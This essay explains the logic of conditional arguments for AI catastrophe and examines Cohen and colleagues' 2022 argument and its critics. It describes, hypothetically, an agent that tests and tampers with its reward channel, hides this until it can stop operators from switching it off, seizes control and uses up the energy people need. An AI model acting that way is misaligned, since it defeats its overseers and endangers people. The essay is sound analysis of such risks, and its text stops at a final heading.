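# Conditional formal arguments for AI catastrophe in academic journals

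## What a conditional argument asserts

To make a conditional argument is to claim that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they do. For example, Michael Cohen and his co-authors argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that, if six assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced artificial agent would probably cause a catastrophe. The paper appeared in August 2022 in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues used similar reasoning in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short policy article published as a Policy Forum in *Science* on 5 April 2024. They argued that an AI system built to maximize its reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity, and they proposed a ban on building the most capable systems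 of this kind.

To judge what either publication establishes, we need to know what asserting an "if" statement commits someone to, and how much doubt about the assumptions carries over to the conclusion. Elementary logic and probability theory answer both questions fairly exactly.

The agents at issue are mainly reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn how their actions affect a numerical reward and choose actions to increase it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's public summary of the 2022 paper, compares such an agent to a dog trying to figure out which actions lead to a treat. The agent is not told where its reward comes from, so it has to form hypotheses from experience. It aims at the total reward it expects over the future, and will give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Such agents have learned to play Go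 and to drive cars. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models. In the common procedure that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, developers collect human choices between pairs of outcomes, fit a neural network that predicts those choices, and derive a reward from it.

The catastrophe is existential. Philosophers use that term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several rival ways to define it precisely. The choice among them matters little here because Cohen has extinction in mind. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he entered for a prize, he restates the 2022 paper's conclusion as the death of everyone.

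### Valid, sound and merely conditional

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that every toaster is a time-travel device, because every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device. This argument is valid even though its premises and conclusion are all false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true.

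An assumption is a stated premise from which the author derives the conclusion. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) takes from informal logic the point that a person can put a premise forward "either assertively or hypothetically". In a conditional argument, the author puts the assumptions forward hypothetically, claiming that the conclusion follows from them but leaving open whether they are true. An objector therefore contradicts the author by showing that the conclusion does not follow, but not by showing that an assumption is false. Cohen writes in his essay that professional computer scientists "certified as valid" the 2022 paper. Even if that is right, in the logician's sense they certified only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. He defends the assumptions separately, in the essay, by attaching a probability to each.

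The link between A and C can be deductive or probabilistic. A single case of A without C refutes the deductive conditional "If A, then C", but not "If A, then probably C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) illustrates the probabilistic link with an inference from a thousand observed swans, all white, to the conclusion that all swans are white. The observations make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it.

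Arguments for AI catastrophe usually conclude that, if their assumptions hold, a dangerous outcome is likely rather than certain. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that advanced systems, under certain assumptions, are *likely* to seek power in dangerous ways. The 2022 argument also has qualified premises. Four of its six assumptions, as Cohen words them in his essay, contain "likely" or "probably". One is that a sufficiently able agent is "likely" to be capable of beating an opponent that plays imperfectly, provided that the game can be won. Because such premises can't support an unqualified conclusion, readers should take the essay's claim that such an agent "would cause everyone to die" to mean that it probably would.

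An argument can have steps that are each likely and still reach a conclusion that is less likely than not. Suppose it has four steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones went as expected. The chance that all four go as expected is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An author who writes "likely" at each step without giving a number therefore leaves it unclear whether the conclusion is more likely than not.

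### Theorems and semi-formal arguments

A theorem is the strictest kind of conditional argument, with every term defined, every condition stated, and the conclusion proved to follow. Marklund and his co-authors, for example, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a stand-in for what its designer wants. Their first theorem is that, under stated conditions, the result stays above a safety threshold only if the stand-in contains at least a certain quantity of information about the designer's true preferences. They argue that this quantity is prohibitive in practice. Readers with the mathematical background can check the proof line by line in an appendix. One condition is that the designer's true rewards for different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and his co-authors name this as a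 limitation and prove a second version that loosens it.

The 2022 paper is a semi-formal argument. It has numbered assumptions and some mathematical notation, but it supports its steps with prose instead of proofs. A reader who accepts the theorem's proof can dispute only its conditions, whereas a reader of the semi-formal argument also has to check whether the prose justifies each step.

Gaps of this kind can often be repaired by adding a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the inference "My table is circular. Therefore, it is not square shaped." Its form alone does not make it valid. One response, which is controversial among logicians, is that it contains an unstated premise, namely that nothing is both circular and square. Similarly, if a step in a semi-formal argument does not quite follow, the author can make the argument valid by adding the missing premise as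 an assumption. In the table example, this introduces no doubt because the missing premise is beyond doubt. In an argument about AI, the missing premise will usually be doubtful, so adding it moves the doubt from the inference to the assumptions without reducing it.

The terms in a theorem have only the meanings its definitions give them. Marklund and his co-authors call a performance catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a chosen threshold, which is no higher than the value the designer could expect from a system that had learned nothing. Their worked example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and ends up risking a blackout, which is far less severe than human extinction. Anyone who wants to use the theorem to support a claim about extinction has to connect the two, probably with an argument in prose.

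### How doubt about the assumptions reaches the conclusion

Let A stand for "all the assumptions hold" and C for "catastrophe occurs". Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of C splits into two parts:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

The last term cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

P(C) ≥ P(A) × P(C given A)

If the argument is valid, the probability of catastrophe (C) given the assumptions (A) is 1, so catastrophe is at least as probable as all the assumptions being true. If the assumptions only make catastrophe probable, this lower bound shrinks in proportion to P(C given A). Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, treat this as the probabilistic counterpart of modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then C" to "C".

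Most of the difficulty lies in judging the assumptions taken together. Suppose someone finds each of six assumptions 90% probable. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If nothing is known about how they depend on one another, that probability can be anything from 40% to 90%.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates the range with a matchbox of length 1 that holds two matches laid lengthwise, one of length 0.9 and one of length 0.8. The lengths represent the probabilities of two propositions, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true. Wherever the matches lie, they overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8. The box could instead hold six matches of length 0.9, each broken where necessary so that the 0.1 it leaves uncovered can fall anywhere.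 If the six gaps don't overlap, they take up 0.6 of the box, and all six matches overlap in the remaining 0.4. If the gaps all fall in the same place, the matches overlap in 0.9 of the box.

| How the six assumptions fail | All six hold | Catastrophe at least, if the link is certain | Catastrophe at least, if the link is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| Independently | 53% | 53% | 48% |
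| Always together | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The general rule behind the top row is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this rule to Patrick Suppes in 1966, and adds that the conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum whenever the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them. A premise that the conclusion does not need adds no uncertainty, even if it is improbable.

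Under this rule, six assumptions that are each 99% probable give the conclusion a probability of at least 94%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the assumptions become less certain. When a six-sided die is rolled, "it will not land on one", "it will not land on two" and so on up to six each have a probability of five in six, about 83%, but they cannot all be true. So if six assumptions are each 83% probable or less, their individual probabilities alone guarantee nothing about the conclusion. Even if the assumptions are independent, the probability that all six are true is at most about 33%. Edgington makes the same point with a lottery of a million tickets, where each ticket is nearly certain to lose but it is practically certain that one of them will win.

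Anyone who wants to put a number on the conclusion therefore has to consider how the assumptions depend on each other. One way is to estimate the probability of the first assumption, then of the second given the first, then of the third given both, and multiply. The product is exact whatever the dependence, though the later estimates can be hard to make. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known attempt to put probabilities on the premises of a complete argument for catastrophe. The other way is to assume the dependence least favourable to the conclusion and add up the probabilities of the ways it could fail. Cohen's essay does this with routes to survival, such as effective laws or the failure of his assumptions in practice. He gives each route what he regards as an optimistic probability and adds them as if no two could occur together, which comes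 to 61% and leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. Any overlap between the routes would lower the total chance of survival. The addition does not show that the individual figures are right.

### False assumptions and unbelievable conclusions

If one of the assumptions is false, P(A) is zero, and so is the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. But the bound leaves out the probability of catastrophe when the assumptions fail, which could still be anything. Sanfilippo and colleagues also give an upper bound. They show that if A has probability x, and C has probability y given A, then the probability of C lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. For someone who thinks the assumptions are only 10% likely to all hold, and catastrophe 90% likely if they do, the probability of catastrophe is between 9% and 99%. Refuting an assumption therefore removes one reason to expect catastrophe but leaves any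 other reasons in place.

Cohen concedes in the essay that an advanced system that escapes his assumptions might still be dangerous for other reasons. For example, training might fail to find the best way of behaving and settle on a worse one that happens to involve seeking power. He thinks this will become rarer as agents improve, but finds it hard to be more than about 97% confident that it won't happen. This matters in practice because engineers can use the assumptions as a list of things to design around. An engineer who builds an agent for which one assumption fails has blocked this route to disaster, but still needs a further argument before calling the agent safe.

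If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, though validity alone doesn't show which one. A similar constraint applies to probabilities. If a reader agrees that an argument from six assumptions is valid but puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, the reader cannot consistently give the six assumptions together a probability above 5%. The probabilities that each one is false must then add up to at least 95 percentage points. That averages about 16 points per assumption, so at least one assumption must have a probability of roughly 84% or lower. If the reader also considers the assumptions independent and equally doubtful, each can have a probability of at most about 61%.

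The first of those figures is milder than one might expect. A person can consistently think each of the six assumptions quite likely and catastrophe very unlikely, if the ways the assumptions might fail hardly overlap. If the argument is only semi-formal, the reader can also doubt its steps without disputing the assumptions, which a theorem with a checked proof rules out.

Logically, neither direction has priority. Someone who is confident of the assumptions should become more worried about catastrophe, and someone who is confident that catastrophe will not happen should become more doubtful of the assumptions. Which of them is reasoning well depends on the grounds each had beforehand. If the 5% rests on evidence about how AI systems behave, the reader can legitimately run the argument backwards to learn something about the assumptions. If it rests only on the conclusion sounding absurd,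 the reader has much weaker grounds for doubting six premises that each looked plausible on their own.

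## How the 2022 AI Magazine paper gets from six assumptions to catastrophe

Cohen wrote the 2022 paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and they introduce its main ideas with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the camera's image, and a reinforcement learning agent receives the result as its reward.

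In reality, nobody can measure how good the world is, and any stand-in, such as economic output or a person's reports of their own satisfaction, introduces errors. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box removes this difficulty by assumption. If the agent still goes wrong, the cause must be the physical route by which the right number reaches it, rather than a mistake in what the designers measured.

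The interviewers asked why the designers don't just tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen replied that a reinforcement learning algorithm works with actions and observations. He had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing between actions, though he didn't claim it was impossible. Language models do now act on written instructions, but their training rewards also have to reach a computer. Designers also can't give the agent a complete description of how the world responds to its actions, as they can for a chess program.

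### Two models that fit the same past

Once the agent has a record of its actions and rewards, it needs a model of what produces the rewards. In the distal model (μ^dist in the paper), reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model (μ^prox), it equals the number the camera sees. The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's own computation. Other models could use numbers further along the route, such as the one that travels down the wire from the camera, but two are enough to show the problem.

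As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards. They come apart only if someone, or the agent itself, holds up a piece of paper with a different number on it. With some made-up readings:

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward on the distal model | Reward on the proximal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary step | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
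| Paper marked "1" before the camera | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

More ordinary experience doesn't help the agent choose between the distal and proximal models. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, and ordinary experience is equally probable under both models. An agent that starts out thinking the distal model is 99 times as likely as the proximal one will still think so after a million ordinary steps.

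One of the interviewers asked where the reward is "actually" coming from. Cohen answered that both models are equally correct as long as the agent never interrupts the channel. Once the paper is in front of the camera, the computer uses the camera's number as the reward, because the designers connected it that way. The agent must therefore get a reward of 1 while the box still shows 0.60, which rules out the distal model.

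Holding up papers during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count would not by itself rule out the proximal model. Cohen discusses a version of this in which the designers press a button to cancel a reward. The distal model stays the same, and the proximal model still fits all the training data after a small change, so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He allows that many such complications might eventually make the proximal model so complex that the agent would disregard it, and says he would like people to look into that.

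The ambiguity also arises without the box. In the University of Oxford summary, a camera delivers reward when it detects a human smile, and the agent tests the proximal model by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the sensor. Agents that receive no reward can face a similar ambiguity. An inverse reinforcement learner watches people, infers their goal, and then pursues that goal itself. Cohen points out that one reliable effect of the recorded human actions is a record of human-like actions in the agent's machine. The agent could take that effect to be the goal, though Cohen thinks such an agent might more plausibly dismiss this hypothesis from the start.

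### The six assumptions

In his essay, Cohen lists the assumptions roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent "will do at least human-level hypothesis generation" about how its unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands what it stands to gain and lose by learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent probably does not have "a large inductive bias" against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. (An inductive bias is a preference for some hypotheses over others before any evidence comes in.)
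4. An experiment that tells the two models apart costs little, according to both models. Cohen adds in brackets that such experiments are possible.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, then it is probably possible for an agent with "a rich enough action space", which means a wide enough range of things it can do.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win.

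The argument uses Assumptions 1 to 4 to establish that the agent would run the experiment with the piece of paper. It uses Assumptions 5 and 6 only for what happens after the agent has seen the result. The next section considers whether the six assumptions are true.

### From two models to an experiment

Under Assumption 1, the agent is at least as good as humans at coming up with hypotheses. Humans can think of the proximal model, so the agent will too. Cohen illustrates this ability with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what scores points, then use the rest to score them.

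The argument also needs Assumption 3, because an agent could think of a hypothesis without taking it seriously. People can think of endless hypotheses that fit everything they have seen, and they rightly ignore them. The assumption is fairly weak, since it requires only that the agent not dismiss the proximal model in advance. The agent can still think the distal model is more likely.

By Assumption 2, the agent then weighs what it would lose by running an experiment against the value of the answer. By Assumption 4, the loss is small. It has to be small under both models because the agent doesn't yet know which is right. Under the distal model, covering the camera doesn't affect the reward, so the agent loses only the chance to do something else in that time. Under the proximal model, a paper marked "1" yields reward while it is in front of the camera. The authors conclude that the agent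 will probably run the experiment.

### When the experiment pays

This step depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent currently earns a reward of about 0.6 per step and gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%. If that model is right, keeping a "1" in front of the camera would earn 1 per step, a gain of 0.4. Suppose too that the experiment reduces the agent's total reward by 1 and settles which model is right. If the distal model is right, the agent goes back to what it was doing and has lost 1.

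With p for the probability of the proximal model, g for the gain per step, T for the number of steps ahead that count and c for the cost, the experiment is worth running if

p × g × T > c

Over 10,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, so the experiment is well worth running. Over 50 steps, the expected gain is only 0.2, so the agent does better to leave the camera alone. The experiment breaks even at 250 steps, where the expected gain is 1.

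The argument therefore doesn't apply to short-horizon agents, which researchers call myopic. An agent that counts only its next 50 rewards can consider the proximal model and reason well about it, but has no reason to test it. In Cohen's terms, Assumption 4 fails because the experiment takes up a large share of the time the agent cares about. Discounting has the same effect. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, all future steps together are worth 100 undiscounted ones, and the expected gain is 0.4, still less than the reward the agent gives up by running the experiment.

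A short horizon protects people in a second way. In the calculation, the gain of 0.4 is available as soon as the agent learns the answer, but people would take the paper down. The agent would have to stop them to keep it up, and that could take much longer than 50 steps. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he finds it hard to imagine an agent that optimizes only the next hour of reward trying to take over the world. But he cautioned that if the agent can break the clock that ends its hour, the designers need to ask how long that would take, because it might take much less time than taking over the world.

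The formula also shows that "large" in Assumption 3 and "small" in Assumption 4 have no fixed size. The further ahead an agent plans, the more strongly it has to be biased against the proximal model to leave it untested. In the interview, Cohen describes an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other and cares about only five more rewards, and says that it obviously shouldn't test them. But with the gain and cost above, one chance in a billion justifies the experiment if the agent has more than 2.5 billion steps ahead of it.

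Some losses from experimenting also grow with the horizon, and these are a bigger problem for the argument. If the operators notice the experiment, they might switch the agent off for good, and it would lose the 0.6 it would have earned at each remaining step. The expected gain and the expected loss then both grow in proportion to T, so planning further ahead no longer helps. With the numbers above, the experiment isn't worthwhile at any horizon if the chance of a permanent shutdown is more than about two-thirds of 1%. Assumption 4 therefore requires that the agent have some experiment that the operators either won't notice or won't much mind. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent with many options can usually find one.

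### From the experiment to taking over

Once the agent has seen the result, it acts on the proximal model and maximizes the number the camera records. Readers may be surprised that this leads to anything worse than an agent sitting behind a piece of paper. One interviewer suggested that the agent could use more modest strategies, such as sealing off its surroundings or editing its own memory so that the reward always reads 1.

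Cohen replied that no such strategy would last, because the operators would see that the agent had stopped doing its job and switch it off. An agent that plans ahead can predict this, so a quick hack followed by a shutdown does not bring the most reward under any model of the world that fits its experience. The plan that brings the most reward includes making sure that nobody can interfere afterwards. Until that plan is ready, the agent has good reason to avoid anything that looks wrong.

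The argument so far implies that taking over would be worthwhile for the agent if it were possible. By Assumption 5, it probably is possible, because nobody has a theoretical argument that an agent acting freely in the world could never gain control of the relevant infrastructure. If the game can be won, Assumption 6 implies that the agent would probably win it against humans, who are the suboptimal players. Cohen and Hutter put both points more simply in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, their article for a general audience in The Conversation, where they assume that an agent can gain this much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition.

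Other AI systems might help humans, but Cohen thinks helpers no more capable than people won't make much difference. He argues that Assumptions 1 to 4 also apply to helpers that are considerably more capable, plan for the long term and learn their goals from experience, so these would take control of their own reward if they could. The most advanced agent can offer to arrange this for all of them if they don't interfere. "This isn't complicated game theory," he told Hear This Idea. His reply is no reason to think that short-horizon agents, or systems that merely imitate people, would accept the offer, and he regards both as much safer.

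The other interviewer questioned whether the difference between the two models matters, since an agent that wants a secure reward seems likely to seize power on either of them. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to make sure that everything went well. But the number on the box is, by stipulation, a correct report of how good the world is, so whatever that agent did to keep it high would be good. On the proximal model, a reward of 1 is compatible with any state of the world, including one with no people in it.

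### Why the agent keeps spending energy

If the agent has won and the camera sees a 1, the reward can't go any higher, but the agent can still raise the probability that it stays there. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the risk of an interruption never falls to zero and that spending more energy can always reduce it further. Cohen and Hutter give asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as examples of the dangers.

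Cohen argues that using up a planet's resources to guard against a one-in-a-million accident sounds absurd because people feel that spending energy is bad in itself, and it isn't clear how a designer would build that feeling into an agent. He describes an agent that could raise its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, and says it would take the actions that do so. At one reward per second, a million years holds about 3 × 10¹³ rewards, so cutting the risk of losing them all from one in a million to one in ten million is worth about 28 million rewards in expectation. On the proximal model, the agent has no reason to avoid the measures that achieve this unless they endanger the signal.

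People also need energy, above all to grow food. According to The Conversation, the agent would compete with humanity "for every joule of usable energy on Earth" and leave none for people to live on. It would kill people by using the energy they need, without being hostile towards them.

The agent might also kill people because they are a threat, which wouldn't require it to consume the planet. In Oxford's summary, for example, the agent might eliminate a person who could remove the photograph from its camera. But this supports a weaker conclusion, because once the agent controls the infrastructure, most people may no longer be able to reach the camera or otherwise interfere, and the agent would gain little by killing them. The conclusion that everyone dies still depends on the argument about energy.

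### Does the conclusion follow?

One commenter on Cohen's essay could follow the argument up to the claim that advanced agents may take control of the process that delivers reward, but couldn't see how the six assumptions alone led to catastrophe. Cohen replied to other parts of the comment but not to this point.

The commenter has a point. At least three things that the derivation needs are missing from the list:

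- The agent has to plan over a long horizon. Cohen does say at the start of his essay that the conclusion concerns agents "planning over the long-term", so he has stated this premise, but outside the list.
- More energy must always make the reward more secure. None of the six assumptions is about energy.
- People must be unable to survive on whatever the agent leaves them, or to keep enough out of its reach.

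The energy premise has to hold even after counting the new risks that each new project brings, and Cohen gives a reason to doubt that it always does. When an interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, he said that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward has less reason to do things nobody has done before, because something might go wrong. He was talking about breaking apart the computer it runs on, but nobody has covered the Earth in defences before either. An agent might reach a level of security at which the safest course is to stop building, and if it did so early enough, there could be energy left for people. This seems unlikely to me, since a cautious agent could still expand slowly with well-tested methods, but the six assumptions don't exclude it.

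None of these premises is far-fetched, but a reader who has judged only the six assumptions hasn't yet judged everything the conclusion rests on.

Cohen has conceded two further problems with the list. One is the wording of Assumption 1, under which the agent forms hypotheses about the dynamics of its environment. Those dynamics include how the environment produces rewards, so the assumption entails that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from. Cohen wrote in reply to the same commenter that the wording doesn't make this clear, and that he regrets it.

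The commenter also argued that an agent could model the source of its reward in detail without pursuing reward. A monk, for example, can form the hypothesis that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, believe it, and still decline to take them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that the deeper motive doesn't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he had tried. Likewise, one can work out what follows from an agent's pursuit of reward without knowing why it pursues reward. This answer holds for agents that pursue reward, but the monk doesn't pursue it, and Assumption 1 alone doesn't exclude him.

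The definition of a reinforcement learning agent as one that acts to increase its reward excludes him. With that definition as a premise, the step is valid. The remaining doubt is whether the systems that developers train with rewards fit the definition, which is an empirical question. Another commenter made a similar complaint about Cohen's claim that any agent able to master new video games must be picking actions to maximize predicted reward, calling it an additional assumption. Cohen said that the claim only fixed the meanings of the words, and the commenter replied that one purpose of assumptions is to fix the meanings of key words. The commenter is right about the logic, because if the derivation depends on a definition, readers need to see it alongside the other premises.

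Cohen's other concession is that Assumption 4, which says that an experiment to distinguish the two models would require little sacrifice, also assumes that such an experiment exists. He noticed this when he considered an agent that stops receiving rewards at some point and knows it. Holding up paper in front of the camera will never show this agent which model is right, because the two no longer differ in anything it can observe. It would be rational for the agent to maximize an average of the two models, weighted by their probabilities. If it is capable enough, it can do nearly as well as possible on both. It would put a "1" in front of the camera and guard it, and would also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box, which by stipulation means making the world good.

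So without an experiment the agent still intervenes in its reward, but the catastrophe doesn't follow. Cohen admits that this "suggests that there is a missing assumption" in the paper. He then defends the paper "on a technicality", which is that people often treat the cost of something that doesn't exist as infinite, so Assumption 4 is false for this agent. This keeps the argument valid, but it also means that anyone who assigns a probability to Assumption 4 has to consider two separate ways it could fail.

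Assumption 5 has a similar gap, which Cohen doesn't mention. It says that a takeover is probably possible if no theoretical argument could rule it out and the agent has a wide enough range of actions, but neither condition is on the list of assumptions. Cohen has designed an agent meant to break the first condition. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. He thinks this setup could allow a theoretical argument that the agent can't interfere with its reward. Both conditions seem much more likely to hold for an agent that acts freely in the world, but whether they do still depends on the particular agent.

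### What "likely" and "sufficiently advanced" leave open

The word "likely" in the assumptions could describe how often something is true across agents, so that most advanced agents would run the experiment and a few wouldn't. It could instead describe the authors' confidence in a general claim. In that case, either practically all advanced agents would run the experiment or practically none would, and the authors think the first is more probable.

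The difference matters once people build more than one agent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from an advanced agent is 10%. On the frequency reading, with ten agents whose outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the 10% instead expresses doubt about a general claim that is true of all the agents or none, the chance stays at 10% however many people build. In his essay, Cohen combines the two readings in a question that is clearer than the original wording: how probable is it that an assumption fails for at least a given percentage of the very advanced agents that people run?

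Cohen explains in the essay that by "sufficiently advanced" he means an AI capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to present an existential risk, except by helping people build something more advanced. Assumption 6 is then nearly true by definition. Cohen more or less accepts this, and says the assumption amounts to the claim that "dangerous AI", as he defines it, is a coherent concept.

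But the same definition makes the earlier assumptions more demanding, because they now have to be true of anything that could take over the world, including systems designed to reason in unusual ways. Cohen has described one such design in theory, a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. He thinks it could outperform humans, and it doesn't satisfy Assumption 2. The derivation is valid only if "advanced" means the same thing throughout. If it instead meant good at forming hypotheses and gathering information, Assumptions 1 and 2 would be easy to accept, but the ability to beat humanity would need a separate argument.

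Being advanced takes more than skill at one task. Cohen says that a chess program would probably fail Assumption 3 however well it played. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than the hypothesis that there is a planet Earth with a computer on it that registers chess wins. The program could keep improving at chess indefinitely without ever giving the second hypothesis serious weight. To satisfy the assumption, an agent needs broad knowledge of the physical world, including cameras and computers, so that representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

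The paper gives no way to measure whether a given system is above the threshold or how far below it is. The interviewers at Hear This Idea asked whether a less advanced agent might cause a smaller catastrophe by the same reasoning. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that can't take over the world gets shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so misbehaving would be a poor way to maximize its long-term reward.

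## Whether the six assumptions are true, and what probability follows

Cohen doesn't claim that every advanced agent would satisfy all six assumptions, and he has designed some that wouldn't. In his essay, he asks how often the assumptions would fail by luck among very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to break them. He assigns these failures higher probabilities than he really believes they have, to give optimists the benefit of the doubt.

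| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's credence in at least that share | His credence in at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% | not given |
| 2. Rational choices about learning | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| 4. A cheap experiment exists | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| 5. Takeover is possible | 10% | 15% | not given |
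| 6. Beats a suboptimal opponent | 1% | 5% | not given |

The second row, for example, gives a 40% chance that Assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of the agents. Assumption 1 seems fairly likely to hold by these figures, but Cohen spends longer answering an objection to it than on any of the other assumptions.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In the 2022 paper, Cohen and his co-authors support Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it were at least as good at working out what causes the depression and what might relieve it. This argument is about ability, and the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope can accept that advanced agents will have it. But they deny that training an agent with reward will generally make it use that ability to get reward.

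Their case rests on how common training methods work. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, a neural network takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s). The training program then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, α is a step size, and R is the reward that followed. A large R makes the network much more likely to do the same thing again. But R only scales the change, so the network doesn't have to receive R as an input and may not represent it at all.

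In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the button press strengthens whatever connects seeing rubbish to putting it away. The agent may later work out what the button does, but pressing it would train the agent to press buttons and leave the rubbish lying around. An agent that cares about tidying therefore has a reason not to press it. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

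Cohen's answer starts from the agent in unfamiliar video games, which has to learn from its first rewards what it should be doing. His opponents replied that people manage this by starting with a rough idea of success and revising it for each game. Cohen thinks this concedes the point, because if reward is the measure of success, asking "what causes success?" and acting on the answer is the same behaviour as doing so with "what causes reward?" He concludes that an agent that gets very good at accruing reward across many settings must be trying to do so in at least some of them. He adds that an agent that has found this strategy effective in new settings would also consider it in familiar ones and discover that it works there.

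The argument is convincing for unfamiliar games. It is weaker for familiar settings, because "works" there has to mean "brings more reward". Turner's tidying agent could consider the strategy, see that it leads away from tidying, and reject it. Cohen has shown that a highly capable agent needs to be able to pursue reward, but not that it would give up a task it already understands to get more reward.

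In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare an AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it grows up and realizes that it can simply take them. They argue that, under mild assumptions, the behaviour that earns the most reward in the long run is to take control of the reward mechanism, and that a smart "reward-motivated" agent would be right to conclude this. Turner can accept all of this because he doesn't think that training finds the optimal behaviour. For example, a learner won't find out that drugs are extremely rewarding unless it tries them or is already looking for reward, and a sensible agent doesn't try everything.

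Both sides also cite human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their overriding aim, so Turner concludes that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce agents that pursue it. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a learned model of the world could simulate situations in which an old habit no longer brings reward, and correct the habit before they arise. How far this helps his case depends on whether developers train on situations in which doing the task and getting the reward require different actions.

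Cohen also says his opponents treat humans as pure reinforcement learners, when people plainly have innate drives such as sexual attraction. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the opponents' account of the brain includes hard-wired reward circuits and learning by prediction, so the criticism is at least overstated. But Cohen is right that people's lack of interest in maximizing dopamine is weak evidence about a system with no innate drives.

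Turner has since narrowed his claim to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without using a learned model of the world to plan. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the claim can fail even for these methods, because the trained network may itself contain a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm. This is plausible for an agent that masters a new game in fifty attempts, since it has to learn from reward within those attempts. Turner also wrote in 2025 that he had overlooked that language models learn about reward from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now says that the question is empirical.

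Even if Turner and Pope are right, an AI might still seize power for a different reason, which would need a separate argument. Pope has remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

### What language models do when they know about the grader

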